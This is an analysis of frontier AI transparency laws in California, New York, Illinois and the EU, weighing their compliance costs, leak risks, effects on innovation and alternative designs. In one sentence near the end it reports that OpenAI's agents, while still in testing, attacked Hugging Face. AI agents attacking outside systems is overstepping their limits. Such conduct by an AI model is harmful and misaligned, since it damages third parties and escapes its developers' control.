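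SB 53 should be easier to defend than the pork law. It treats Californian and outside developers alike, and many of the companies it covers are based in California. It also mainly requires developers to write and send documents, whereas farmers had to rebuild barns to keep selling pork in California. A stronger challenge could arise if many states passed conflicting rules about how to train or test a model, because a company might then be unable to obey them all.

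A federal reporting law would avoid this objection, since Congress has the power to regulate interstate commerce. It would also have a firmer legal basis than Biden's order. But it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, and a duty to report specific facts would be the most likely to do so.

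## What do these duties cost, and do they hold back innovation?

For the very large companies that have the heaviest duties, writing and filing the required documents costs little compared with their revenue. Other burdens are harder to measure and could matter more. A developer might delay a release, lose secrets to a hacker, face conflicting rules, or skip a test because it would have to report a bad result. Most of the evidence on these burdens comes from older laws that covered many thousands of smaller firms, so it applies only partly to frontier AI developers.

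### What a developer spends

Assume that a developer needs 20 full-time staff to comply, at $400,000 each including overheads. That comes to $8 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue spent on compliance |
|---|---|
| $500 million | 1.6% |
| $5 billion | 0.16% |
| $50 billion | 0.016% |

The largest company in the table takes in $8 million in about 84 minutes. An expense of that size would be noticeable for the smallest company, especially if it were losing money.

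Official estimates of the paperwork alone are much lower. When the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in 2024, it expected them to take about 5,000 hours a year across no more than 15 companies, or at least 333 hours each. If an employee costs $400,000 a year and works 2,000 hours, that is $200 an hour, or about $67,000 per company. But the estimate covered only the time spent answering the department's questions, and an agency that wants to make a rule has a reason to expect a light burden.

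A higher estimate comes from California's consumer privacy law. A 2019 assessment for the state's Attorney General assumed that each firm with more than 500 employees would spend $2 million to prepare for the law. The estimated total was $55 billion because the law covered so many firms. At $2 million each, eight frontier developers would spend $16 million in total.

A law's cost to a company is the extra money the company spends because of it. In a letter reproduced in a floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025), Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". If 15 of the 20 staff in the example would have had the same jobs without the law, the law adds only $2 million a year to the company's costs. For the same reason, it may also add less information than it seems to.

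The best-known European estimates of compliance costs do not apply well to frontier developers. A study for the European Commission (Renda et al., 2021) estimated that complying with the proposed AI Act would cost about €29,000 a year for a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to build, or 17%. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the study to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Members of the study team objected that few AI systems would count as high-risk, and that the 17% applied only to companies that had none of the required practices in place. The study also predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Nor can the 17% be scaled up to a $1 billion training run, where it would come to $170 million, because a safety report does not take ten times as long to write when the training run costs ten times as much.

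### What governments spend

California's fiscal analysts estimated the state's own costs for SB 53:

| Office | Work | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Receiving and reviewing reports, yearly summaries | Possibly low millions of dollars a year, plus set-up costs |
| Department of Technology | Yearly advice on definitions | Possibly hundreds of thousands a year |
| Department of Justice | Lawsuits and a yearly report on whistleblowers | At least low hundreds of thousands, if it hires staff to enforce the law |

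Estimates of the government's costs are rough because they depend on how many people each office hires. The most precise estimate is for an earlier draft of the bill, which would have required incident reports to go to the Department of Justice. The department told the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) that it would need eight new staff, at $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, and that it could not cover this from its existing budget. The legislature then gave most of the work to Cal OES.

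California's taxpayers cover the state's administrative costs, whereas New York charges large developers. Under New York General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, each large developer pays a "pro rata" share of the state's cost of administering the act. The statute doesn't set an amount or specify whether the shares are equal or depend on revenue. If the office cost $4 million a year and eight developers paid equally, each would owe $500,000, or 0.1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Costs are probably still low, since the office's first full-time hire was announced only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Illinois also charges large developers a fee, according to BillTrack50.

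Fees on the companies an office regulates let it grow without competing with schools and hospitals for public money, but they also give those companies a reason to keep it small.

### Does reporting delay releases?

Delaying a release could cost far more than paying compliance staff. If a new model would bring in $10 million a day, a two-week wait would cost $140 million in revenue, more than 17 times the annual compliance budget in the example. But the three state laws impose no waiting period, and signatories of the EU code can avoid a delay by writing their framework while the model is still training, so that it is finished two weeks before release.

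The argument about delay is therefore mainly an argument against licensing. In 2026 some US officials wanted to test models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration tests medicines. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied that this approach suits AI poorly because "AI models are not drugs". That objection has little force against a law that lets a company release a model whenever it likes.

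Companies have held products back from Europe. In 2024, for example, Meta withheld a Llama model that could process images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. That dispute was mostly about limits on using Europeans' personal data for training, which restrict how developers build a product rather than require them to report on it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within nine months of California's SB 53 taking effect. The law did not stop frontier releases, but nobody knows whether it slowed them. If the Midas Project is right that OpenAI skipped assessments it had promised, some of the speed of these releases came from not complying.

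### Could the reports leak?

When SB 53 was before the legislature, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet warned that Cal OES would have to protect developers' risk summaries from criminals and foreign governments. They wrote that "without ironclad safeguards", the reports could make people less safe.

Hackers have broken into government systems that hold other kinds of compulsory reports. In January 2024 they broke into a federal system that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weak points. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran the system, found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but warned the plants that they might have done so. In 2016 hackers entered the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and took unpublished earnings reports, which traders used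 to make at least $4.1 million.

The chemical case is a close parallel, because those files also described dangers that an attacker could exploit. Cal OES holds much less, since SB 53 requires only summaries and short statements. The AI Office holds unredacted frameworks and may obtain model weights, so a breach there would be far worse.

Published documents can help competitors even if nobody steals anything. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) examined size thresholds in European accounting rules and a German crackdown on firms that had not published their accounts. It found that forcing firms to publish discouraged innovation, apparently because rivals learned from the accounts, and concentrated the remaining innovation in a few large firms. Most of the firms in the study were small and had kept their finances private, whereas frontier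 developers already publish long system cards and can redact trade secrets, so the effect on them should be weaker.

Disclosure can also benefit the company that discloses. In 1964 Congress extended disclosure rules to large US companies whose shares traded outside the stock exchanges. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) estimated that shares of the most affected companies beat comparable ones by 11.5% to 22.1% between when the law was proposed and when it took effect. Investors evidently thought the information was worth more than the cost of disclosing it. Business customers might also value reliable safety reports, but they can't read those sent confidentially to Cal OES.

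### Reporting to several governments

Economist Patrick McLaughlin calls the danger of many state AI laws the "50-state tollbooth problem" in the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026). He compares it to the medieval Rhine, where ships had to stop repeatedly to pay local tolls. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and calls for a single federal law to override the states' rules.

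So far the states' requirements are nearly identical, and a developer can use one framework and one transparency report for both California and New York. Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois adds a small formatting rule, which requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable. Davis Wright Tremaine lists the agencies, audits and whistleblower rules as the differences that need separate planning.

The cost of adding more states depends on whether they copy one another's rules. If analysing an incident and writing the first report cost $40,000, and adapting it for each additional state cost $5,000, reporting an incident to three states would cost $50,000 and reporting it to all 50 would cost $285,000. If every state used its own definitions and each report needed the full analysis, reporting to all 50 would cost $2 million. A company with $50 billion in revenue could afford that, but its safety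 staff would be writing reports while the incident was still unfolding.

Differences between Europe and the United States are larger. CSIS found that developers selling in the EU must manage more kinds of risk, such as large-scale manipulation. They can meet both sets of rules with one document only if they write it to the European standard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, which would save paperwork but let the strictest government set the rules for everyone.

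### Do the rules keep out new companies?

The libertarian magazine *Reason* criticized AI regulation in an article headlined *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026). Critics who call regulation self-serving often suspect that large companies welcome rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. Studies of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, give this suspicion some support.

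- Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared venture capital deals for technology firms in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to the American firms, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the amount raised in an average deal by 39.6%.
- Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR, and the number of new ones fell by half.
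- Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked which outside technology firms more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the GDPR took effect, use of these firms had fallen by 15% and the market had become 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining. By the end of 2018, websites were using as many outside firms as before.

The GDPR restricts what almost any business may do with personal data, so it could make an app unprofitable or illegal. The frontier laws mostly require developers to produce documents, and their thresholds exempt nearly all start-ups. So although these studies are good evidence that broad rules can harm small firms, they are weak evidence that the frontier laws will.

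A size threshold may lead companies to stay small to avoid the rules that apply above it. Ewens, Xiao and Xu found that American public companies cluster just below the size at which disclosure and governance rules apply. From how far companies went to stay below that size, they estimated that the rules cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value, although the rules explained only a small part of the fall in the number of public companies. In France, where many labour rules start at 50 employees, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) found fewer innovative firms just below that threshold. They estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by more than 5%, with almost all of the loss in minor improvements rather than major inventions.

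An AI developer has less reason to keep its revenue at $499 million, just below the threshold. In the worked example, crossing the threshold costs $8 million a year, while a company whose revenue is doubling would give up hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue by staying below it. The computation threshold is easier to manipulate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that strict duties would encourage developers to find creative ways to count computation, much as people split cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 at which American banks must report them.

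### Not looking for bad news

A duty to disclose test results can lead a company to run fewer tests. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) modelled this effect in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. When disclosure is voluntary, a company can test a product, advertise a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. Testing is less attractive if the company must disclose both.

Suppose a test costs $2 million and the company expects to save $4 million by finding problems early. It gains $2 million by testing. Now suppose the test has a 10% chance of a result that the company must disclose, at a cost of $50 million in lost business. That adds an expected cost of $5 million, so the company loses $3 million on average by testing and is financially better off not running the test.

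The model is theoretical, and nobody has shown that SB 53 has reduced testing. Frontier developers also have strong reasons to test, since customers ask for results and a dangerous AI system could ruin the developer. The duties are most likely to discourage optional research into unlikely dangers, which no customer has requested. The EU limits this problem by requiring model evaluations, so a provider cannot lawfully skip them to avoid finding risks. In the US states, a developer has to run only the tests it promised in its own framework.

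### The veto of SB 1047 and the narrower law

SB 1047 would have created a state board to regulate frontier models. Its duties would have applied not only to developers but also to companies that rent out computing power, which would have had to check who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he objected mainly that it regulated models by size and ignored how people used them. He wrote that it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, while smaller, more specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He warned that the law could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics also feared the bill's computation threshold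 would become obsolete, and that later state bills shifted from liability towards transparency.

The objection about use is reasonable for, say, a model that summarises emails. It is weaker for catastrophic risk, because a developer can't know in advance which user of a general-purpose model will ask for help with a pathogen. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by the computation used to train them but demands less of their developers.

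The legislature narrowed SB 53 before passing it. Between July and September 2025, it dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and made assessments of internal use confidential instead of public. Each change saved companies money or protected their secrets, but left outsiders with less to check.

### Too much or too little?

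Some critics of heavy regulation accept compulsory disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A rule that prescribes a particular test may be out of date within a year, but a duty to publish whatever tests a company uses still applies when the tests change.

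Others object to the laws' focus on developers. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, also for AEI, argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the models' risks, and that developers cannot do it alone. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, considers it broadly feasible to regulate how people use AI within a country, but much harder to regulate its development at a global frontier. A hospital regulator can judge a medical AI tool better than Cal OES can. But when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they were still in testing, and no industry regulator would have been responsible for them.

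The White House objects to the states acting at all. One official told Newsday that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". Governor Hochul called the federal approach an "abdication of responsibility".

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), by contrast, argues that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard because it does not require reasonable safeguards and is hard to update. ARI's later blueprint therefore includes minimum federal standards.

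CSIS also doubts that the common measures are enough, calling them a minimum that all sides could accept. It cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

The developers have changed their minds more than once. OpenAI called for licences for powerful models in 2023, then opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. It later endorsed the Illinois law, including its audit requirement, as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. OpenAI now wants to strengthen SB 53. Anthropic wrote in August 2024 that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. A year later, it supported SB 53 and criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates"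 of SB 1047.

Anthropic gave a commercial reason for its support. Without a common rule, it said, competition could push laboratories to cut back their safety work and disclosures. This is plausible because a company that alone publishes unflattering results may lose customers to one that publishes nothing. The argument can be right even though it is self-interested, but self-interest makes a developer's endorsement poor evidence that a law is strict enough.

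OpenAI has also published a blueprint for a federal law that would require severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and outside audits. A review for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that these duties are steps in a sequence, and that the blueprint leaves out their prerequisites. For example, developers must measure the same things before their reports can be compared.

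### Cheaper designs and what they give up

**Size thresholds** save money for the companies least able to afford compliance. But the three business groups that opposed SB 53 objected to its revenue threshold because a small company can build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. They quoted Bommasani and colleagues, who had advised against "generic developer-level thresholds" for the same reason. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues, conversely, that too broad a definition burdens relatively harmless models.

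Scaling duties to a developer's size reduces this conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress described by the Foundation for American Innovation, every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical incidents. Large developers would also need an outside party to check that they follow their chosen framework, and only very large ones would need a licensed body to judge whether their safety practices are good enough. That last, expensive duty would fall on the companies that can most easily afford it, but a small developer's weak safeguards would still go unexamined.

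**Accepting one report in several places** removes duplicate work. All three states can accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, but Illinois will do so only if the rule also matches its requirements on catastrophic risk and independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If Congress required incident reports but not audits, a developer might be able to stop reporting separately to California but would still have to report to Illinois.

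The states do not recognise one another's reports. This matters little for now, because a developer can meet all three incident deadlines by sending much the same text to each state within 72 hours. The secure platform that Narayan proposes for sharing reports could also let a company file a single report for all the states that joined.

Developers would save more if California accepted incident reports written for the EU, or if the EU accepted California's. California would learn about more incidents from the EU reports and receive an analysis of their causes. But if the EU accepted California's short statements, the AI Office would lose that analysis and would not hear about many of the incidents.

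Protecting companies' secrets makes reporting safer for them but makes the reports harder for officials to use. The audit is the Illinois law's main advance on other states' laws, but DLA Piper (2026) found no provision explicitly giving any state body the right to see the unredacted audit report. Letting a few officials read the full report on the developer's premises would lower the risk of a leak without making them rely on the developer's redactions.

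**A right to correct mistakes** would protect companies from fines for honest errors. The business groups wanted at least 60 days to fix a violation, arguing that $1 million was too much for "a possible paperwork error". A grace period for a missing page in a framework would do the public almost no harm, but one for a hidden incident would remove the deterrent, as does a law that punishes companies only for refusing to comply. A legislature could limit the grace period to published documents.

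**Review clauses** keep a law from burdening models that are no longer at the frontier. The July draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but the final law leaves changes to the legislature. This gives companies more certainty and keeps elected representatives in control, but an outdated threshold may stay in force for years.
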